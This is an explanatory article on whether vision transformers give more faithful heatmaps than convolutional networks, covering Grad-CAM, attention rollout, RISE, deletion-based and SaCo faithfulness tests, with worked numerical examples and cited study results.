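# Do vision transformers produce more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks?

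## What is a faithful heatmap, and how does each kind of network get one?

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture against a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "car". A heatmap scores each pixel or patch of the picture by its importance to the classifier's answer, and is usually shown in colour over the picture. Clinicians, engineers and auditors use heatmaps to check which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. A heatmap is faithful if the parts it marks as important actually drove the answer.

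Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which have dominated the field since the early 2010s, or vision transformers, which joined them in 2020. Vision transformers have a reputation for giving better heatmaps, largely because they already compute weights between image patches that anyone can plot. Testing that reputation requires knowing how each network gets from pixels to a score, because heatmap methods depend on that process.

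### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network slides filters across an image. Each filter is a small grid of learned weights, often 3×3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply new filters to earlier feature maps and shrink the grid at intervals, so each cell summarises a larger part of the image. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used as the convolutional reference point, turns a 224×224-pixel image into 2,048 feature maps of only 7×7 cells. It averages each map and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the predicted class is the network's confidence.

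*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224 image with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches in a 14×14 grid. The network maps each patch to a vector, called a token, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image, and the network computes its prediction from that token's final vector.

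The tokens exchange information through attention. From every token the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the key vectors. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ takes in the value of token $j$, and each row of $A$ sums to one. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, runs twelve such operations ("heads") side by side in each of its twelve layers. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps have a residual connection, which means that the network adds a step's input to its output, so a token always carries part of its earlier self forward.

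A convolutional network has locality and neighbourhood structure built into every layer, whereas in a ViT any patch can draw on any other patch from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention heads reached and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it, while others stayed local. Because ViTs have less of this structure built in, they need more training data. After training on ImageNet alone, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and they overtook them only with 14 to 300 million training images. When a ViT is compared with a ResNet, the two have therefore often been trained differently as well.

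The Swin transformer falls between these designs. The network, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts from patches of 4×4 pixels and computes attention only within windows of 7×7 patches. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next, so that information can cross their borders. On the first grid of 56×56 patches, using windows cuts the number of patch pairs 64-fold. Between stages, the network merges each group of 2×2 neighbouring patches into one, which shrinks the grid from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, the same sizes as in a ResNet. Transformers that shrink the grid in stages like this are called hierarchical transformers. Swin has no class token, and its classification layer uses the average of the final 7×7 grid, much as ResNet-50's does.

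### Faithfulness and plausibility

A classifier trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass may label an image "cow" because of the grass. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the grass and not the cow, though it would look wrong to a viewer. A heatmap that outlined the cow would look right but would mislead the viewer about why the classifier chose that label.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network used, whether or not a person would have used it. Plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person considers relevant, such as the object in a photograph or the lesion in a scan. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives grass as an example of a cue that a network might use and a person might not, and explains how such cues affect testing. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, a test that compares its heatmap with a box drawn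 around the car will penalise the heatmap for correctly highlighting the road. The pointing game is one such test. It counts a hit when the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the box, so it measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) define faithfulness more precisely in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. A pixel's score should represent its influence on the prediction, so pixels with higher scores should have more effect, and a larger gap between two scores should correspond to a larger gap in effect. Most tests check only part of this strict requirement.

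The difference between a faithful heatmap and a plausible one matters in practice. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. Their heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures turned out to be skewed: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is good evidence that the heatmaps had been faithful, although a plausibility test, such as checking whether the map marks the stethoscope, might well have scored them lower.

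### Grad-CAM

An explanation method is the procedure that computes a heatmap for a given network and image. The one in widest use on convolutional networks is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues built on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to whole object parts but still have a spatial layout. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $y^c$ the score of class $c$ before the softmax. Grad-CAM first asks how strongly each feature map pushes the class score up, by averaging the gradient over the map's $Z$ cells:

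$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right)$$

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets $0.5 \cdot 4 - 0.2 \cdot 1 = 1.8$. A cell with values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to zero on the reasoning that the cell probably belongs to another class. The last step enlarges the small grid to the image's size by interpolation.

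ResNet-50 computes a class score by averaging its last feature maps and taking a weighted sum, so the sum inside the brackets splits that score exactly (apart from a constant) among the 49 cells. The step from cells to pixels is still inexact, because each cell covers a block of 32×32 pixels on the enlarged heatmap but its value depends on a much larger part of the image.

Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout, which both ResNets and Swin have. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, describes the two adjustments usually made for a ViT. The first is to drop the class token and arrange the remaining 196 tokens in their 14×14 grid, so that each component of the token vectors serves as a feature map. The second is to use the tokens that enter the last layer, where the class token can still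 attend to them. The benchmark's ViT classifies from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the output and have zero gradient.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion, a slow but direct method that covers one part of the image after another and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, but a correlation of 0.254 leaves most of the occlusion ranking unexplained.

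### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses a transformer's attention matrices to trace how tokens mix across layers, back to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it for text. Tokens mix more with each layer, and by the upper layers each one combines information from many others. A high attention weight on token 5 there does not show that the model is relying on word 5 of the input, or on patch 5 of an image.

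For each layer it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $W$, and allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies the layers together, starting from $R_0 = I$:

$$R_l = \hat{A}_l R_{l-1}$$

For ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, these are twelve 197×197 matrices. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final product, with the class token's own entry removed, reshaped into a 14×14 grid and enlarged.

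An example with two layers and three tokens (the class token and patches 1 and 2) shows why the multiplication matters. In layer 2 the class token attends to the three with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so patch 1 seems three times as important as patch 2. After the identity is mixed in, the row reads 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. Now suppose that in layer 1, again after mixing, the class token's row was (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), patch 1's row (0, 0.6, 0.4) and patch 2's row (0, 0, 1). The rollout for the class token is

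$$0.6\,(0.7, 0.1, 0.2) + 0.3\,(0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.1\,(0, 0, 1) = (0.42, 0.24, 0.34).$$

Patch 2 comes out ahead, because patch 1 had taken in a good deal of patch 2 before the class token drew on it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each input word's importance by blanking it out. The last layer's plain attention from the class token had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger pretrained language model, with input gradients as the reference, the figures were 0.09 and 0.13, so success on the small model doesn't guarantee similar results on larger ones. They also warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) raises the same reservation, treating rollout as a description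 of what attention passes along, not of how the token vectors evolve. There is a separate dispute over whether attention can count as an explanation at all.

Rollout has two limits that affect comparisons between networks. It is not class-specific, so on a photograph of a cat and a dog it returns the same map for "cat" and "dog", while Grad-CAM returns a different map for each. It also needs a class token that attends to the whole image. This rules out convolutional networks, which have no attention matrices, and Swin, which has neither a class token nor attention that spans the image. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout could be applied to one of the seven networks they class as vision transformers.

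### RISE

RISE treats the network as a sealed box. It hides random parts of the image, records the confidence each time, and averages the masks with the confidences as weights. For an image $I$, a network $f$ and $N$ masks $M_i$ with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

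where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. In words, $S(\lambda)$ is the average confidence over the masks that leave $\lambda$ visible. A pixel of no importance therefore does not score zero. It scores roughly the average confidence over all masks, and only the differences between pixels carry information.

Petsiuk and colleagues drew random masks of 7×7 cells, each cell visible with probability one half, and enlarged them smoothly to 256×256 pixels. They then cut a 224×224 piece from each at a random offset to vary the position of the cell borders. They didn't mask pixels individually because scattered pixel changes can affect a network's output for reasons that have little to do with content, and because the number of possible masks would be astronomical. They used 4,000 masks per heatmap for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires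 a run of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward run and part of a backward one per heatmap. Even with thousands of masks, some of their heatmaps had background noise because the number of masks was limited.

RISE does not use the network's internals, so it works on all three designs and at the same resolution for each. However, its results depend on how the network responds when parts of the image are blacked out, and convolutional networks and transformers respond differently.

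| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | Swin | ViT with 16-pixel patches | Class-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | yes, 7×7 grid | yes, 7×7 grid | yes, 14×14 grid after refolding the tokens | yes |
| Attention rollout | no | no | yes, 14×14 grid | no |
| RISE | yes, 7×7 masks with random shifts | yes, same masks | yes, same masks | yes |

The grid sizes hold for images of 224×224 pixels.

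### Deletion and insertion scores

A test of faithfulness has to involve the network and leave out human opinion. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that have since become standard. The deletion test removes the pixels the heatmap ranks highest first and tracks the network's confidence in its original answer. If the heatmap gives the highest ranks to the pixels the network relied on, confidence drops quickly and the area under the curve is small, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a degraded image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the rising confidence curve, so a higher score is better.

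The cow classifier serves as an example. Divide the photograph into four equal parts: the cow, the sky, the grass on the left and the grass on the right. One heatmap ranks them left grass, right grass, sky, cow. The other ranks them cow, sky, right grass, left grass. Deleting one part at a time, and blacking it out, might give these confidences in "cow":

| Share of image removed | Grass-first heatmap | Cow-first heatmap |
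|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area under each curve is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the grass-first heatmap, the four heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20, so the deletion score is $0.25 \times 1.20 = 0.30$. For the cow-first heatmap, the heights are 0.875, 0.825, 0.70 and 0.35, so the score is $0.25 \times 2.75 \approx 0.69$. The grass-first heatmap looks wrong, but it rightly gets the better score, which is the much lower one. The pointing game would have given the hit to the cow-first heatmap.

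If insertion also starts from a black image, it adds little information here, because inserting in the grass-first order produces the same five images as deleting in the cow-first order, in reverse. The grass-first map therefore has an insertion score of 0.69. In practice the two scores measure different things because researchers usually use a different fill, meaning whatever replaces the removed pixels, for each. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image for insertion because an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, and blurring softens such false edges. They used a constant value for deletion because blurring small regions hardly hurts a good classifier, which can fill in the detail from the surroundings.

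These choices favour different kinds of heatmap. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion is more trustworthy than insertion because it starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts far away, from a pure black image in that paper. Sharp maps did better on deletion in the paper's tests, while spread-out maps did better on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence early.

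Both scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Doubling the gap between two heatmap values changes neither score if the ranks stay the same, so neither can check the full requirement that Wu and colleagues set out. They also point out a problem with removing pixels cumulatively. The lowest-ranked tenth of the image is removed only after the other nine tenths are gone, so the test never measures the effect of removing it from an intact image.

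### Network-method pairs

A deletion score depends on the network, the explanation method applied to it, and the particular test used. The scores that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for two convolutional networks on ImageNet show all three influences.

| Explanation method | ResNet-50, deletion | VGG16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
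| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE beats Grad-CAM in every comparison on the same network, so the choice of method affects the score. Scores also differ between networks when the method is the same, but which network does better depends on the test. VGG16 has the better deletion scores and ResNet-50 the better insertion scores. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's better values to its being the better classifier, but their deletion scores don't fit that explanation. One possible cause of the differences is the networks' confidence. A deletion curve starts at the network's confidence in the intact image, so higher confidence adds area under the curve whatever the heatmap. If every confidence for the cow picture were half as high, the grass-first heatmap would score 0.15 instead of 0.30, with its ranking unchanged.

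Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers often change the network and the method together. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defects on semiconductor wafers and paired each with the method that seemed most natural for it. A small ViT with attention rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, while Swin and two convolutional networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better). The heatmaps also differed in resolution. On the 64×64 pixel images, Swin's last grid has only 2×2 cells, so its Grad-CAM heatmap has four values for the whole wafer, while rollout on the ViT uses 256 patches. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison evaluates pairs of networks and methods, not architectures alone. The gap in scores may come from the network, the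 method, or the choice to fill deleted pixels with zeros. Attributing it to the network would require using the same method and test on every network. Rollout cannot be used for this because it does not run on a ResNet or on Swin. Grad-CAM can, but only with a different layer and grid for the ViT. RISE works on all of them, but it blacks out large parts of the image.

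## Does attention make transformers more interpretable by nature?

The argument for transformers is that they produce a heatmap as part of their normal computation. To classify an image, a ViT computes how much weight each token gives to every other token. Plotting the class token's weights in the last layer therefore takes no gradients, random masks or extra runs of the network. A convolutional network computes no such weights, so its users have to apply a method like Grad-CAM afterwards.

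Medical-imaging papers have made this argument most forcefully, since clinicians want to know what a diagnosis is based on. In *Is it Time to Replace CNNs with Transformers for Medical Images?*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, on retinal photographs, skin lesions and mammograms. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, their accuracy was about the same, so interpretability could decide between them. Attention, they wrote, "provides, for free, new insight into how the model makes decisions". They also argued that pooling makes Grad-CAM maps coarse, that 16-pixel patches give a finer picture, and that attention models the interaction between every pair of regions. Their evidence was a set of example images in which attention fell on the edge of a skin lesion or on bleeding in the retina. Such examples are evidence of plausibility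 rather than faithfulness, and they conceded that the difference in quality "has yet to be quantified".

Surveys in the field repeated the idea. *Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2022) says self-attention has an "inherent suitability" to interpretability, but also reports that most medical applications had deployed ViTs as black boxes. *Vision Transformers in Medical Computer Vision* (2022) lists interpretability through the attention module as an advantage of ViTs over convolutional networks. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (June 2026), on leukaemia detection, still mentioned attention maps as a potential clinical advantage, to be weighed against the transformer's greater need for data.

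Two studies go beyond example images from a single design. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists reading chest X-rays for collapsed lungs judged attention-based maps useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM maps in 39%. The attention-based maps also did better on a perturbation test of faithfulness, which measures how the model's output changes when the image is altered. But "attention-based" covers anything from a plot of raw attention weights to methods that add a good deal to them, and the difference matters.

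*Neural Transformers for Intraductal Papillary Mucosal Neoplasms (IPMN) Classification in MRI images* (2022) used rollout on a transformer and Grad-CAM on convolutional networks to explain how each classified pancreatic cysts. It concluded that the transformer focused on the cysts, while the convolutional networks relied on features not strictly related to them. The rollout maps often highlighted the cyst even when the transformer misclassified it, which the paper attributes to the raw data or to too little training data. But a map that highlights the cyst whether the classification is right or wrong may show where the cyst is and little about how the network classified it.

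### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention gives the class token the sum $\sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is its weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. The weight sets how much of $v_j$ is added, but the token's effect on the prediction also depends on what $v_j$ contains. Chefer, Gur and Wolf called it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its weights in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020).

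In a hypothetical network with a single attention head, where class scores are weighted sums of the attention output, each patch's contribution to a class score is its attention weight times the effect of its value vector on that score. A patch can therefore have a large attention weight but contribute little.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of value on "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Effect of value on "dog" | Contribution to "dog" |
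|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The attention map ranks patch 1 highest, then patch 2, then patch 3. For "cat", patch 1 hardly matters, patch 2 provides nearly all the support, and patch 3 counts against the answer. Attention weights are never negative, so a plot of them cannot show that patch 3 counts against "cat". For "dog", the contributions are quite different but the weights are the same, because the model computes class scores only in the classification layer, after the last attention step. Rollout therefore gives the same map for every class. It also adds up paths along which positive and negative contributions should have cancelled, which Chefer and colleagues give as a reason why it often highlights irrelevant tokens.

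The attention matrices also leave out the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. The feed-forward networks can strengthen or cancel what a token has just taken in. Rollout accounts for the residual connections only roughly, by giving the attention output a weight of one half in every layer and for every image. When the attention output is much smaller than the vector it is added to, one half is too much, and rollout overstates how much the tokens have mixed. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

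The dispute began with language models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year with "Attention is not not Explanation". According to Wu and colleagues, the critics held that attention weights should agree with gradient rankings or with the size of the token vectors, and the defenders replied that attention is interpretable under certain circumstances.

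### High attention on empty background

Some large ViTs put their highest attention weights on patches of plain background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced this to a small group of unusual tokens. They found these tokens in DeiT-III (trained with class labels), OpenCLIP (trained with image captions) and DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images), but not in the older DINO model, whose tidy attention maps had greatly helped the reputation of transformers.

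The unusual tokens made up about 2% of all tokens, and their output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, they began to stand out around layer 15, and only after a third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as stretches of uniform background.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single token vectors to find out what information the outlier tokens held. The models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from outliers. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image, with 69.0% accuracy against 65.8% for ordinary tokens on ImageNet, and 79.1% against 17.1% on a dataset of aircraft types. The researchers think the network learns to recognise patches with little information of their own and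 reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

If so, a high attention weight on such a token correctly shows where the class token drew information from. But plotting that weight over a patch of sky is a mistake, because the token started as that patch and holds other information by the upper layers. Any method that maps token scores back onto the image grid has the same problem.

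To fix this, they added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input, which the network can use as storage and discards at the output. The long vectors disappeared from the patch tokens in all three kinds of model, and accuracy barely changed: DINOv2 went from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet, and DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%. The score of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on a standard test with DINOv2 features, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP features.

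*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the main findings and confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps. It also found outliers in smaller models, including a base-size OpenCLIP that had at least as many as a much larger one. In one DINOv2 model, a patch with a vector of normal length drew extreme attention, so long vectors don't explain every artefact. Swin also had long vectors, but they clustered on meaningful regions instead of appearing as isolated spots. The cause of the outliers is still unresolved. Removing them may not require retraining, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) does so by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

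Cleaner attention maps are easier to read and better for finding objects, but they still show only attention weights. They leave out the value vectors and are not specific to any class.

### Making the map depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the matrices that go into it. Their method draws on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique that starts from the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In an ordinary layer, an output $i$ with relevance $R_i$ shares it among the inputs $x_j$ in proportion to what each contributed through its weight $w_{ji}$, counting positive contributions only:

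$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'i})^+}\, R_i$$

If an output has relevance 1 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

This scheme works poorly where transformers combine two computed quantities. A residual connection that computes $100 + (-99) = 1$ would pass back relevances of 100 and −99, which add up correctly but are useless as scores. The matrix products inside attention do not preserve the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two parts so that they add up to the original total and neither exceeds it. In the example, they become about 0.503 and 0.497.

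At each attention block $b$ they then have two numbers for every attention weight: its relevance $R^{(b)}$, and the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$, which measures how the score of the chosen class would change if that weight rose slightly. They multiply the two, drop negative products, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+$$

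The product of these matrices over all blocks replaces the rollout product, and the class token's row is again the heatmap. Because the gradient is computed for one class, the same photograph now gives different maps for "cat" and "dog".

They ran a deletion test on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, measuring accuracy instead of confidence (lower is better). Their method scored 17.0, about three points better than rollout, while raw last-layer attention scored 24.0 and Grad-CAM 34.1. When they masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, their method beat rollout by only one point. Using only the last block's matrix, without multiplying across layers, still gave 18.0, so most of the gain over raw attention came from relevance and gradients.

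Grad-CAM performed poorly, but adapting it differently can change the ranking. Chefer and colleagues treated the class token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map, rather than refolding the patch tokens into a grid. They called this the best way they had found to adapt it.

### Repairing the backward pass

Gradient-based heatmaps also have problems in transformers. A common method multiplies each input by its gradient. In a classical convolutional network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values and zero out the rest, these products and the matching terms for the network's biases (constant offsets) add up exactly to the class score. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) call this property completeness in *LibraGrad* and prove that several standard transformer layers break it.

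Multiplication is one reason input-times-gradient attributions can fail to add up to the output. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the output. Attention can cause the same error because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. LayerNorm, which subtracts a token vector's mean and divides by its spread, causes the opposite error. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is close to zero and the attributions add up to nearly nothing, even though everything the next layer receives has come through that step.

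AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) addresses the problem with new propagation rules. It splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors, so the two copies of $x$ in the example get 4.5 each. It derives a separate rule for the softmax and passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP can be computed as input times gradient with modified non-linear layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through the attention weights.

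LibraGrad treats attention the same way. It changes the gradients but not the forward pass. It treats the attention weights as constants, so gradient flows only through the values, and it also holds constant the divisor in LayerNorm and the gates in activation functions. On seven transformers, six of them large, the average gap between the class score and the sum of the attributions fell from 11.0 to 0.0. AttnLRP still left a gap of 13.6.

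A complete heatmap is not necessarily faithful, since a map that gave the whole score to one corner pixel would also be complete. Mehri and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests on 1,000 images per dataset, where higher scores are better. The repair raised the average score of FullGrad+, a general gradient method that sums attributions over all layers, from 40.6 to 64.2. Raw attention scored 42.6 and a random heatmap 25.4. In an ablation on one model, the LayerNorm repair mattered most. Removing it lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, while removing the attention repair lowered it to 65.2. The method also helped on MLP-Mixer, a network with no attention.

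Grad-CAM looks better than raw attention here as well. On ViT-Large, the multi-layer variant that Mehri and colleagues used scored 48.6 before any repair, compared with 39.1 for raw attention. They also found that raw attention did better than rollout on a ViT-Base with ImageNet images, but Chefer and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same design, so neither paper's ranking of the simpler methods looks secure.

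The repairs don't carry over to every transformer. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, point out that AttnLRP has no published rules for the steps that make a transformer hierarchical, such as Swin's patch merging. When they extended it naively to five such networks, the relevance either collapsed to zero or grew several-fold as it was propagated backward. The maps still passed tests of whether their highest point lay on the object, so a broken explanation can look sound. They are promoting their own replacement, but this warning doesn't depend on it.

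### Ten methods on three transformers

Deletion scores, as Wu and colleagues observed, depend only on the ranking of the pixels and remove them cumulatively. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), changes both. It sorts the pixels by score and cuts them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. For each group $i$ it computes the total heatmap score $s_i$ and the drop in confidence $d_i$ when that group alone gives way to the image's mean value. It then compares every pair of groups:

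$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Group $i$ is always the one the heatmap ranks higher. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a random heatmap should score about zero.

Suppose three groups have heatmap scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first group has a higher score than the second, but removing it lowers confidence less, so this pair subtracts the difference between their scores, which is 3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 5 and 2. The coefficient is $(-3 + 5 + 2)/10 = 0.4$. If the first two groups had nearly equal scores, the mistake would have barely lowered the coefficient.

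Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten explanation methods on ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base, with images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over the three networks:

| Explanation method | What it uses | $K=5$ | $K=10$ | $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | attention and gradients, all layers | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
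| Transformer Attribution (Chefer and colleagues) | relevance and gradients, all layers | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | attention and gradients | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | relevance | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | attention, all layers | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
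| Grad-CAM | gradients, last layer | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Conservative LRP | relevance | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | relevance | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Methods that use attention generally did better than those that don't, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they are more faithful on the whole. They single out raw attention as the exception, though it is the heatmap that a transformer supposedly provides without extra work. With ten groups, it barely beats Integrated Gradients, a general-purpose method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image, and with twenty it falls behind. Grad-CAM scored low with the same adaptation that Chefer and colleagues used.

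Wu and colleagues tested how much the better methods gain from combining attention across layers and from adding gradients. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.184. Combining attention across all layers raised the score to 0.245, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.378, and doing both raised it to 0.456. Gradients roughly doubled the score with or without the other layers, while the other layers added a third at most. Three of the four figures match those for raw attention, rollout and Transformer-MM in the main results, so the ablation is mostly the same evidence regrouped. The results also suggest that the relevance propagation in Chefer's 2020 method is unnecessary, because Transformer-MM, which multiplies attention by gradients directly, does better at every group size.

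The study found flaws in the older measures. On several that delete pixels, a random heatmap scored about as well as established methods, and better than some, including Chefer's. Integrated Gradients scored best on three of those measures but worst on a fourth, which removes the least important pixels first. SaCo's rankings of individual images correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the four other measures, which correlated at 0.48 with one another. In one example comparing three heatmaps, one of them random, removing the top 30% of the pixels had already cut the confidence by more than 0.9 for each, so the rest of the curve could not be used to distinguish them.

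SaCo has weaknesses too. Its rankings depend on the number of groups. ATTCAT ranks sixth with five groups and second with twenty. SaCo also replaces pixels with a flat colour, which can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the heatmap, though it replaces only a tenth of the image at a time. Most important here, the study ranks explanation methods for transformers and includes no convolutional network, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.114 on three ViTs doesn't indicate what it would score on a ResNet-50.

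### What access to attention provides

A ViT's attention weights show exactly how the tokens mixed in each layer, on a 14×14 grid, and take only one forward pass to compute. Finding which patches supported the answer also requires the value vectors and some link to the class score, and the methods that did best in these studies get that link from gradients. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) found a similar ordering for medical images in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*. Across ViTs with several kinds of pretraining, attention maps generally beat Grad-CAM but did worse than methods designed for transformers, and the researchers judged that the usefulness of attention maps depends on context.

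Convolutional networks also have built-in maps. A ResNet-50's forward pass splits each class score among the 49 cells of its last grid, giving each cell a positive or negative share. A ViT's attention map has four times as many cells, but its values are not shares of any class score. Mehri and colleagues attribute the success of gradient explanations on classical convolutional networks to completeness. Users have to alter a ViT's backward pass to restore completeness.

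## Why do transformers cope better with missing image patches?

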